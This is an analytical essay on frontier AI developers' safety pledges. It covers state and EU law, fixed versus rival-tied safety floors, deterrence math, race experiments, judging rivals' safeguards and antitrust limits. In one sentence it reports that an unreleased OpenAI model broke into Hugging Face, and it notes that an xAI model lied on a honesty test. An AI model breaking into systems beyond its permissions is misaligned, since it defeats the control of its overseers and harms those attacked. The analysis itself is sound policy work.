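California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need to give advance notice or get permission, even to lower its floor.

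New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now similar. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have set a minimum, though vague, standard of safety by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

European law goes further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to have adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, offers one way to comply. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. This looks very much like the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the EU's AI Office can challenge its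 judgement and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

| Law | What it fixes | Does it set a minimum level of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework and following it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Reducing severe risks, and for signatories, stopping if risks are unacceptable | Partly, since developers define "acceptable" subject to the regulator's review |

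A law that enforces only a company's own framework can discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one firm promises a safety level of 7 and reaches 6, while another promises 4 and reaches it. The first firm is much safer, but it is the only one that has broken the law. Lawyers at both would advise promising less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. A state may therefore be unable to enforce some of the promises in the company's better-known policy.

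### How high to set the floor

A firm will be tempted to abandon a floor high enough to change its behaviour, and a floor low enough to survive any amount of competition may require nothing the firm wouldn't do anyway. To see how these effects combine, suppose competition would push a firm down to level 2 if it had no floor or gave its floor up. A higher floor is less likely to survive.

| Height of the floor | Chance that the firm keeps it | Average gain over level 2 | Chance of being at level 7 or above |
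|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.95 | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 2.4 | 0% |
| 7 | 40% | 2.0 | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 10% |

The average gain is the number of levels gained multiplied by the chance of keeping them, so a floor of 5 gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If each extra level does about as much good as the last, 5 is the best choice. If nothing below level 7 would prevent a catastrophe, the floor should be 7, even though the firm will probably abandon it.

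Much of the argument over Anthropic's policy depends on how much moderate safety measures would help. Karnofsky rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless developers adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone now plans. He looks for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", which leads him to moderate goals. Someone who believes that moderate protection will fail against very powerful AI has good reason to prefer a demanding promise, even one that might be broken.

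The table leaves out some of what happens when a firm abandons a fixed floor. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections after withdrawing the pause, so an overambitious pledge can still produce lasting gains. But Anthropic also lost the trust of people who had relied on its word, and fewer of them will believe its next promise.

Some commitments avoid most of this trade-off because they place little burden on the firm. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. A firm can also promise never to remove a safeguard that it already runs successfully. This promise requires nothing new at first, but it becomes more demanding as competition grows, and the firm can raise the floor each time a new safeguard proves workable. But such a floor rises only as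 fast as the firm's safeguards improve, and the firm's models may become dangerous faster.

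## How far one firm's weakening spreads under each anchor

Every anchor except the fixed floor can move when rivals weaken, and we can count how many firms it takes to move each one.

### How many firms it takes

Rank n firms from the highest safety level to the lowest, and call the place that sets the anchor k. With five firms, k is 1 for the leader anchor, 3 for the median and 5 for the least-careful anchor. Now pick any safety level t. If the firm in place k is below t, at most k − 1 firms are at t or above, so at least n − k + 1 firms are below it. The reverse also holds, because once that many firms are below t, too few remain to fill the top k places. In short:

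the k-th highest level is below t exactly when at least n − k + 1 firms are below t

With five firms, the number is one for the least-careful anchor (5 − 5 + 1), three for the median (5 − 3 + 1) and all five for the leader anchor (5 − 1 + 1).

The count includes firms that were already below t, so a single firm can sometimes lower the median or even the leader anchor. Firms A to E start at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. A and B are already below 5, so the median drops below 5 as soon as one other firm does. The table shows how many firms would have to weaken to bring each anchor below a given level.

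| To bring the anchor below | Least-careful anchor (now 2) | Median anchor (now 5) | Leader anchor (now 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | already there | already there | 1 |
| 5 | already there | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | already there | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

It also matters which firm weakens. The next table changes one firm at a time and leaves the other four at their starting levels.

| Change | Least-careful anchor | Median anchor | Leader anchor | Fixed floor |
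|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| A falls from 2 to 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| C falls from 5 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| E falls from 9 to 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A's collapse is probably the most alarming of these changes, but it moves only the least-careful anchor. E can lower the leader anchor by three levels on its own, but no further, because the next-highest firm, D, is still at 6.

### After the anchor moves

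How much harm a lower anchor does depends on whether firms may follow it down. Suppose C falls from 5 to 3 just before all five firms carry out a median pledge. Under a two-sided rule, where firms follow the median down as well as up, every firm ends at 4 instead of 5, including C, which has to climb back one level. C's two-level drop therefore lowers the group's total by five, from 25 to 20.

Under a one-sided rule, D and E stay at 6 and 9 while the others rise to the median, so the levels add up to 27 instead of 30. The damage is smaller because nobody follows C down, but A and B have to improve less.

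The same thing happens on a larger scale under the leader anchor. If E falls to 6 before its rivals have moved, a one-sided pledge requires them to improve by a total of 7 levels instead of 19. E could fall this way only if it broke its own pledge or had never signed one.

When firms have all adjusted to the same level, rather than still being spread out, none is below that level yet, so lowering the anchor takes the full n − k + 1 firms. A similar count gives the number needed to raise it again, since the k-th highest level reaches t when at least k firms are at t or above. The table assumes five firms that start at the same level.

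| Anchor | Firms that must weaken to lower it | Firms that must improve to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Least-careful | 1 | 5 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Leader | 5 | 1 |

The least-careful anchor is especially prone to a downward ratchet. If all five firms are at 2 and A falls to 0, a two-sided pledge lets the other four follow. If they do, and A later returns to 2, the lowest level is still 0, so none of the others has to come back up. Under the leader anchor, a single firm that returns to its old level restores the old standard.

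The number of firms matters most when they weaken for separate reasons. Suppose each of the five firms has a 10 per cent chance of weakening in a given year. If they weaken independently, at least one weakens in about 41 per cent of years, at least three in about 0.9 per cent, and all five in about 0.001 per cent. But a shortage of investment or a change of government policy that affects every firm alike could weaken them all in the same year. If the firms always weaken together, the chance is 10 per cent under every anchor except the fixed floor, which stays where it is.

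### Matching with a shortfall

Standards can also slide without any firm breaking away. Suppose five firms are all at 5 and each promises to match the last round's median. In practice, each ends up 0.25 below it, perhaps because it judges its own safeguards generously or buys a cheaper version. The next median is then 4.75, and the firms fall short of that too:

level after t rounds = 5 − 0.25t

After ten rounds the level has fallen by half, to 2.5, although no firm was ever more than 0.25 below the standard it was trying to meet. A fixed floor at 3 would stop the decline after eight rounds.

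When every firm is at the same level, switching to another rival-based anchor would not help, because the lowest, middle and highest levels are the same. To keep the anchor at 5, one firm must stay at 5 if the pledge is tied to the most careful firm, three if it is tied to the median, and all five if it is tied to the least careful. If only two firms stay at 5 under a median pledge, the other three keep falling by 0.25 a round, and a two-sided rule lets the two careful firms lower their levels too.

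The 0.25 is invented, but people do tend to match each other with a shortfall. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member of the group:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution

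A student who contributed a token lost 0.6 overall, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table would count for real money. They played only once, so nobody could contribute to build a reputation.

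*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used the same table with 140 students, who also played ten ordinary rounds and guessed in each round what the others would give. The mix of people was similar in the two experiments.

| Type of student | 44 students | 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more when others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Gives nothing whatever others do | about 30% | 23% |
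| Gives more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other patterns | about 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators, the people who gave more when others did, still gave somewhat less than the others' average. In the smaller experiment, only four students matched that average exactly at every point, and 11.9 per cent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues predicted that contributions would spiral downwards if such people played repeatedly.

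The ten rounds confirmed this, with contributions starting at about 8 tokens and falling by roughly 0.64 a round. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter replaced the students with simulated players. Contributions stayed at about 8 when these players gave exactly what they expected others to give, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when the players followed the students' real tables. Giving every simulated player the same average table produced nearly the same decline until the last few rounds. Imperfect matching was enough to cause the decline, though free riders sped it up.

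The average table was approximately:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone expects the others to repeat their last contribution, a group that starts at 8 tokens falls to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settles near 1.7. The real decline was slower because students only partly revised their expectations after each round. AI companies that are slow to notice a rival lowering its standards might likewise lower their own more slowly, though they would be just as slow to notice an improvement.

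Matching could be more stable among companies than among these students, for two reasons. Frontier developers face the same few rivals for years, while the experiment reshuffled the groups every round and kept everyone anonymous, so a student could not punish or reward a particular partner. Developers also get some private benefit from safeguards, such as customers' trust, while the students lost money on every token.

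In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also found copying, in a setting closer to AI competition. They had 338 people play companies in two-player races. Safe development moved a player forward one step a round. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but each unsafe round raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

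Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the data did not support this. In further analysis, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they warn against reading them as proof that one unsafe move causes the next.

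### The threat to match a rival's decline

A defender of the least-careful anchor could object that this argument assumes A will weaken its safeguards in the first place. If A knows that every rival will follow, it will gain no lasting advantage by weakening them, and it may keep them. The spread would then rarely happen.

Game theory gives a condition for this to work. Suppose two firms choose in every period whether to keep a safeguard. A firm receives R per period when both keep it, T when it alone drops the safeguard, and P when both have dropped it, with T > R > P. Let d be the weight a firm puts on the next period, so that d = 0.9 means a payoff next period is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Each firm keeps its safeguard until the other drops its own, then drops it for good.

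A firm that keeps the safeguard forever receives R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − d). A firm that drops it receives T once and P in every later period, which adds up to T + dP ÷ (1 − d). Keeping the safeguard is at least as good when:

R ÷ (1 − d) ≥ T + dP ÷ (1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms in d gives:

d ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the firm must value the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current one's (2 ÷ 4 = 0.5). Most companies value it more than that, unless a period lasts several years.

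The condition gets harder to meet if rivals take time to notice. If they respond only after L periods, the firm that dropped its safeguard enjoys the higher payoff T for all of them, and the condition becomes:

d^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With the same payoffs and a lag of three periods, d must be at least about 0.79, the cube root of 0.5. A firm may also discount the future because it thinks the race could end soon. If it puts a weight of 0.9 on the next period but sees a 20 per cent chance that the race will end before then, its effective weight is 0.72. The threat would work with a lag of one period but fail with a lag of three.

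The deterrence argument favours the least-careful anchor, because only that anchor responds whenever one firm weakens. If all five firms are at 5 and A falls to 2, the median is still 5. A median pledge therefore doesn't permit the other four to follow A, and it includes no threat that could have stopped A. The same is true of the leader anchor, the fixed floor and any one-sided rule, because a design that keeps one firm's decline from spreading also removes the threat of retaliation that could deter it.

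The deterrent has to be very effective to justify this exposure. Suppose that without a threat each of the five firms has a 20 per cent chance of falling from level 5 to level 2, and that the others don't follow. The expected loss is 0.6 levels per firm (0.2 × 3). With a threat, each firm is less likely to fall, but a single fall brings all five down to level 2. The expected loss is therefore the same if the chance that at least one firm falls is also 20 per cent. If firms decide independently, this happens when each firm's own chance is about 4.4 per cent, so the threat has to prevent more than three quarters of the declines to break even.

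Existing clauses are also weak deterrents. OpenAI's clause permits the company to lower its safeguards but doesn't commit it to doing so. If OpenAI keeps its promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully, lowering them can't make the world much more dangerous for the rival that weakened first. Doing so could still deter that rival by removing a commercial advantage, but OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, which might therefore keep part of that advantage.

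### When the threat fails

#### The least careful firm has little to lose

Deterrence requires R to be greater than P, meaning that the firm is worse off once everyone has dropped the safeguard. Suppose A thinks the danger is exaggerated and values a world without the safeguard at 3.5 per period. With T = 5 and R = 3, d would have to be at least 1.33, which is impossible because d can't exceed 1. A would be happy for the others to drop the safeguard too, so the threat doesn't deter it. The firm most likely to weaken first is probably one that places little value on its rivals' safeguards, so the threat may be weakest against the firm it most needs to deter.

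*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who regard the race between states as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state does worse by racing alone (T) than under mutual restraint (R), so it will hold back without being threatened if it is confident that the others are holding back too. If AI companies are in the same position, a promise to match the least careful rival adds little deterrence and could worry rivals who would otherwise have trusted each other.

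#### Retaliation also hurts careful firms

In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs each of five firms 3 units, each firm gains a net 2 units when everyone takes part. If firm A drops out, it still gets 4 units of protection without paying, while each of the others gets 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. If the others then retaliate by dropping out too, everyone gets 0. A loses 4 units per period, but the four careful firms also lose 1 each. People outside the industry, who had no part in the dispute, lose protection as well.

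Penalties aimed at the firm that weakened would avoid much of this spread. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished individual free riders heavily, even when punishing cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more others punished them.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, apply a similar idea to AI companies. In their model, a firm keeps developing safely but slows down a rival that has just acted unsafely, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Doing so also slows the firm itself. If the prize for winning is large and the penalty is severe enough to halt both firms, this strategy does better than unsafe development wherever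 safe development would be best for everyone but would otherwise lose out under competition. The model also shows that too much punishment can be harmful, because it can prevent risky development that is worth having.

#### A mistake can set it off

A firm may retaliate against a decline that never happened, and under the rule in the formula, one such false alarm ends cooperation for good. If each period carries a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting through 20 periods without one is 36 per cent.

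The firms could agree to restore their safeguards after a while, but a shorter punishment deters less. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a firm that drops the safeguard for one period gains 2 and then loses 2 in each period of punishment. A two-period punishment deters the firm only if it values the next period at least 0.62 times as much as the current one, compared with 0.5 times if the punishment lasts forever.

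### What formal models of AI races find

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the threat its best theoretical support. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed, or keep pace with safety research and avoid the risk.

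The threat of a race can hold both firms to the safe pace if the pace is at least as profitable for each of them as racing together. This agrees with the formula above. The firms in the basic model see each other's moves at once, so the lag L is zero, d^L equals 1, and the condition reduces to R ≥ P. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the requirement is:

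λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is the rate at which disaster occurs, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The right-hand side is how much faster both firms' profits grow when they race, so the firms hold back only if the danger outweighs that gain. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, λ must be at least 0.5. Below that, either firm does better by racing, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it.

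The threat works over a smaller range when rivals are slow to notice. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can hide a new model from rivals until they deploy it, and derive the longest lag at which the safe pace still holds. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a limit of about 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6 and about 0.61 when λ is 0.9. Once λ reaches 1, the safe pace holds at any lag, because a firm would gain nothing by racing even if its rival never found out. The threat is therefore useful only for moderate dangers, and the smaller the danger, the sooner rivals must notice for the threat to work.

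The assumption that danger depends only on the more advanced firm makes retaliation look better, because a rival that starts racing from behind adds no risk until it takes the lead. If risks instead add up across firms, as they largely do for accidents, retaliation is a harsher threat but also does more damage when a firm carries it out.

Earlier models are less encouraging. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates many firms that tend to imitate whichever strategy earns the most. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. When the race is short and the prize for winning is very large, adding the copiers doesn't change the outcome. In such a race, if unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development still takes over when the risk of a setback is between about 33 and 78 per cent, even though firms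 would do better if they were all safe. Copying does better in long races, where a firm's income from each round matters more than the final prize.

The models reach different results partly because they assume races end differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits indefinitely, so they always have more to lose by starting a race. In the short races that Han and colleagues study, an unsafe firm gets ahead before a firm that copies its rivals can respond, and the large prize outweighs any later retaliation. If a company expects whichever firm automates AI research first to gain a permanent lead, its situation is closer to the short race, and rivals who lowered their safety standards to match its own would probably act too late to deter it.

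In the later model by Fernández Domingos and Han, the danger to the firm itself also has to be high. Starting safely and then copying the rival was the most successful strategy when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, firms did better by starting unsafely and then copying, and at 10 per cent by ignoring safety altogether. These figures are risks to the winner. A danger that falls mainly on the public would restrain a firm less.

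*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models conditional pledges more directly. In its model, two firms may promise to develop safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. A firm that breaks the promise may face a penalty from its partner or an outside institution, while a firm that refuses to promise faces none. Because the penalty applies only to the firm that broke its promise, the other firm doesn't have to abandon its own safeguards to enforce the deal.

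Two-firm models cannot be used to compare the three anchors based on rivals, because a firm with only one rival faces the same lowest, median and highest rival level. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports races with up to five players, but used language models in place of people. The effect of adding competitors varied from one language model to another, and some models could recall the rules but not keep track of the race. The results are therefore poor evidence of how five companies would respond to one another. The counting argument still shows how far each pledge would let a decline spread, but no experiment has yet tested whether companies would lower their standards when their pledges allowed it.

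## Whether a firm can tell where its rivals stand

So far, the safety levels of firms A to E have been common knowledge. Real developers have to estimate their rivals' levels from tests and published documents, and some pledges depend on those estimates much more than others.

### What each anchor requires a firm to know

| Anchor | What the firm must establish | Who has the evidence, and would they share it? |
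|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Its own level | The firm already has it |
| Least-careful | That one capable rival is weak | The weak rival, which would rather hide it |
| Median | Which firms are above the middle and which are below | Every rival, and only the strong ones have much reason to share |
| Leader | That one rival is strong | The strong rival, which is glad to share it |

Firms struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 protections. But a firm can examine its own model and question the people who built its safeguards. Under the rival-based pledges, a firm must still assess itself, and it also needs information about other companies.

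A firm with a median pledge doesn't need its rivals' exact figures. If C is at 5 and knows that A and B are lower and D and E are higher, the median is 5. Firms that disclose nothing are a bigger problem. Suppose C knows that D is at 6 and E is at 9 but knows nothing about A and B. If C assumes that both are below 5, the median is 5. If it leaves them out, the median is 6, and if it assumes they are at least as careful as E, the median is 9. A median pledge therefore needs a rule for firms that disclose nothing, and a firm that wants to save money will prefer a rule that counts them as weak.

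When a pledge is tied to the most careful firm, it is easier to show that the standard has risen than that it has fallen. One rival with stronger safeguards is enough to raise it. If the pledge also lets a firm lower its safeguards when the standard falls, the firm must show that no rival is still at the old level.

### Strong safeguards are easier to see than weak ones

Companies have reason to publicize good safeguards, which can attract customers and recruits, and to keep quiet about weak ones, since admitting to them may attract regulators and attackers. A firm that ties its pledge to the most careful company can therefore usually rely on what that company volunteers, but a firm that ties its pledge to the least careful rival has to do some investigating.

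The 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute fits this pattern. The institute sent questions about safety practices to nine AI companies, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Those five also had the highest scores in the institute's index, partly because the index gives credit for answering the survey and for disclosure generally. xAI, which had answered for the previous edition, did not reply and fell from fourth place to seventh.

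A careful company may keep quiet about its safeguards to protect trade secrets or to stop attackers from studying its filters, so a rival that reads silence as a sign of weakness might be wrong. Silence alone could hardly meet the requirement in OpenAI's clause to "rigorously confirm" a rival's weakness.

### Two judgements about a rival

Before a firm relaxes a safeguard because of a rival, it has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough to count and that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. Williams and colleagues put these judgements before the question of whether total risk would stay the same. They found that companies' frameworks don't explain how to make either judgement.

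#### Whether the model has crossed a threshold

The dangerous error is to overrate the rival's model, because the firm may then relax its safeguards in response to a threat that doesn't exist. The rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that differ from the firm's own. Suppose both companies have a model that completes a hazardous task in 20 per cent of attempts. If the rival counts a success when any of ten independent attempts works, it will report 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the firm allows only one attempt, it could think it was far behind.

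Outsiders may not even know which model they are looking at. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes Google's February 2026 update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a difficult reasoning test. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing safety evaluations applied, then released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Gallagher infers that people had probably been using an unannounced model during that week.

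#### Whether the safeguards are equivalent

In this judgement the dangerous error is to underrate the rival's protections. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why a firm might do so:

- The rival may keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons.
- A tester who only sees how the model behaves may miss other measures, including those the rival took before release.
- Two companies may use different techniques and get equally good results, so a firm that looks for its own technique at the rival will wrongly find it missing.
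- Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

A rival may rely partly on suspending customers who repeatedly ask for help with weapons. A tester who sends only a few requests won't trigger a suspension, so they may underestimate the rival's protection.

#### Why both errors favour lower safeguards

The firm saves money only if it finds that its rival is dangerous and poorly protected. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safeguards or underestimate a competitor's, and that commercial pressure could make this worse. Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic when it judged its own models.

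A firm can wrongly conclude that a rival is weaker even if nobody lies. Suppose a test rates an equivalent rival as weaker 10 per cent of the time. If the firm accepts that welcome result at once, but repeats the test up to twice after any other result, it will reach the wrong conclusion about 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³).

Self-interest has the same effect on a pledge tied to the most careful firm, because a company can avoid an expense by deciding that a rival's safeguard isn't better than its own. But a rival proud of its safeguard will readily publish evidence that it is better. A company wrongly accused of weak protections could also object, though it might have to reveal those protections to prove its point.

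### How often a pledge would misfire

Suppose five firms are all at the same level, and one of them checks its four rivals. It wrongly rates each rival as weaker 10 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. Under a least-careful pledge, one mistake is enough to trigger the clause:

chance of at least one false trigger = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

A pledge tied to the median is much more robust to mistakes about rivals. The firm knows its own level, so the median of the five firms appears to fall only if it wrongly rates at least three of its four rivals as weaker than they are. The chance of this is about 0.4 per cent. If the pledge counts only the four rivals, the median is the midpoint between the middle two, so two mistakes are enough to lower it, and the chance rises to about 5 per cent.

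The table shows how the result changes if the firm repeats tests that gave unwelcome results, as described above, or if one flaw in its method affects all four judgements.

| How the firm makes mistakes | False trigger, least-careful anchor | False trigger, median anchor of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per rival, independently | 34% | 0.4% |
| 27% per rival, after repeating unwelcome tests | 72% | 6% |
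| 10%, always about all four rivals together | 10% | 10% |

The median loses its advantage in the last row because a firm that uses one flawed test on every rival has in effect made only one judgement, however many rivals it assesses.

A leader pledge can wrongly lead a firm to raise its standard. If the firm overrates each rival 10 per cent of the time, there is again a 34 per cent chance that at least one appears to have set a higher standard. This could cost the firm a lot of money, but it gives the public more protection. The firm also has a strong reason to look for the mistake.

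Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false findings if weak rivals are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100 rivals are weaker, and the test detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 equivalent ones. Half of its findings are then wrong. If the firm acts only when a second, independent test agrees, about 90 per cent of its findings will be right. A pledge could easily include this requirement, which would give "rigorously confirm" a definite meaning.

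### What outside measurements show

Independent scores could spare firms from judging their competitors. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Vague promises received less credit than firm ones. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

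The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than the frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including safety test results and real incidents. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute index | 0.33 (Mistral) | 0.88 (Z.ai) | 2.66 (Anthropic) |

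Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the index. Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI last in each. Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind in the study, at 21 per cent to 20, but well behind it in the index, at 1.32 to 2.01. SaferAI says Meta scored higher because its framework contains more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. For a pledge limited to these five companies, the most and least careful firms would be the same under either measure, but the median firm would differ.

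This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it ranked third in its study.

Z.ai, the middle company in the index, has not published a safety framework at all, so SaferAI left it out of its study.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best provision found in any framework on each criterion, compared with 34 per cent for Anthropic, the overall leader. A pledge to match the best rival on every safeguard could therefore be much more demanding than a pledge to match the company with the highest overall score.

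Neither measure shows how well a company's safeguards work in practice. SaferAI scored what the frameworks promise, and its researchers warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also checked whether a process existed, not how good it was. A promise can also mean less than it seems to, and Gallagher gives the example of xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

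The institute's index covers some actual conduct, but it is based mostly on public information, and the institute cannot verify companies' claims. The institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Google DeepMind would need to know how rivals protect their weights to apply its own test of whether its security matches that of similar models.

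Scores also go out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced nine months later. A rival that used the study to set its safeguards today would be matching a policy no longer in force.

### Testing, auditing and reporting

Companies can get better evidence by testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This helps a company judge its rival's capabilities, because it can give both models the same test under the same conditions. It helps less with judging safeguards, since a tester can't see how well the rival protects its weights or monitors its staff.

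Felstead points out that the exercise covered only publicly released models. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released, so a similar exercise would have missed it. Companies would need each other's consent to test unreleased models, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to give it.

An auditor with inside access could see more, but how much a rival can learn from the audit depends on the standard it checks against. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's compliance framework for California's law defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed the framework, and a rival would learn very little about how safe Anthropic was.

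For a reciprocal pledge, the auditor would have to apply one standard to every firm. Felstead discusses a proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tests all their models. If one model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the auditor notifies the others, who pause too. The same arrangement could support a median pledge. The auditor would learn all five firms' levels but tell C only that the median is 5, keeping its rivals' information confidential. METR has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but an auditor would need similar access to the other developers to calculate a useful median.

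Shared reporting has the same gap in membership. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set up a voluntary arrangement for its members to exchange safety information, though Felstead found very few public details about how it works. He lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This group includes the four highest-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and none of the other five. The Forum can help careful firms learn from each other, but it is poorly placed to identify the least careful one.

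### Competition law and confidentiality

American antitrust law limits how far rivals may cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

Under antitrust law, a joint promise to delay models could count as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead sees little legal risk if a company pauses on its own, and considerable risk if several sign a contract to pause. The risk of using a shared auditor is somewhere in between, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies defend the arrangement. If a law required the pause, complying with it would not break antitrust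 law.

By this reasoning, a reciprocal pledge that one firm writes and publishes alone is probably fairly safe. The risk grows if the firm then exchanges private information with its rivals to check whether they are meeting the same standard, because a court might see the exchange as a sign of an agreement.

Antitrust risk also depends on the type of information shared. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause problems. The agencies distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, output or strategic plans. AI developers could probably exchange details of new attacks and defences on the same basis, but the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate on capabilities or release dates. Anthropic's promises depend partly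 on whether a competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model, and plans for its next model are among a competitor's most sensitive commercial information.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the existing companies from new competitors. According to Mondaq, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department also has a process for reviewing proposed collaborations and was reportedly considering new guidance.

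The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover pacing agreements. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether current law was enough or whether companies needed clearer guidance.

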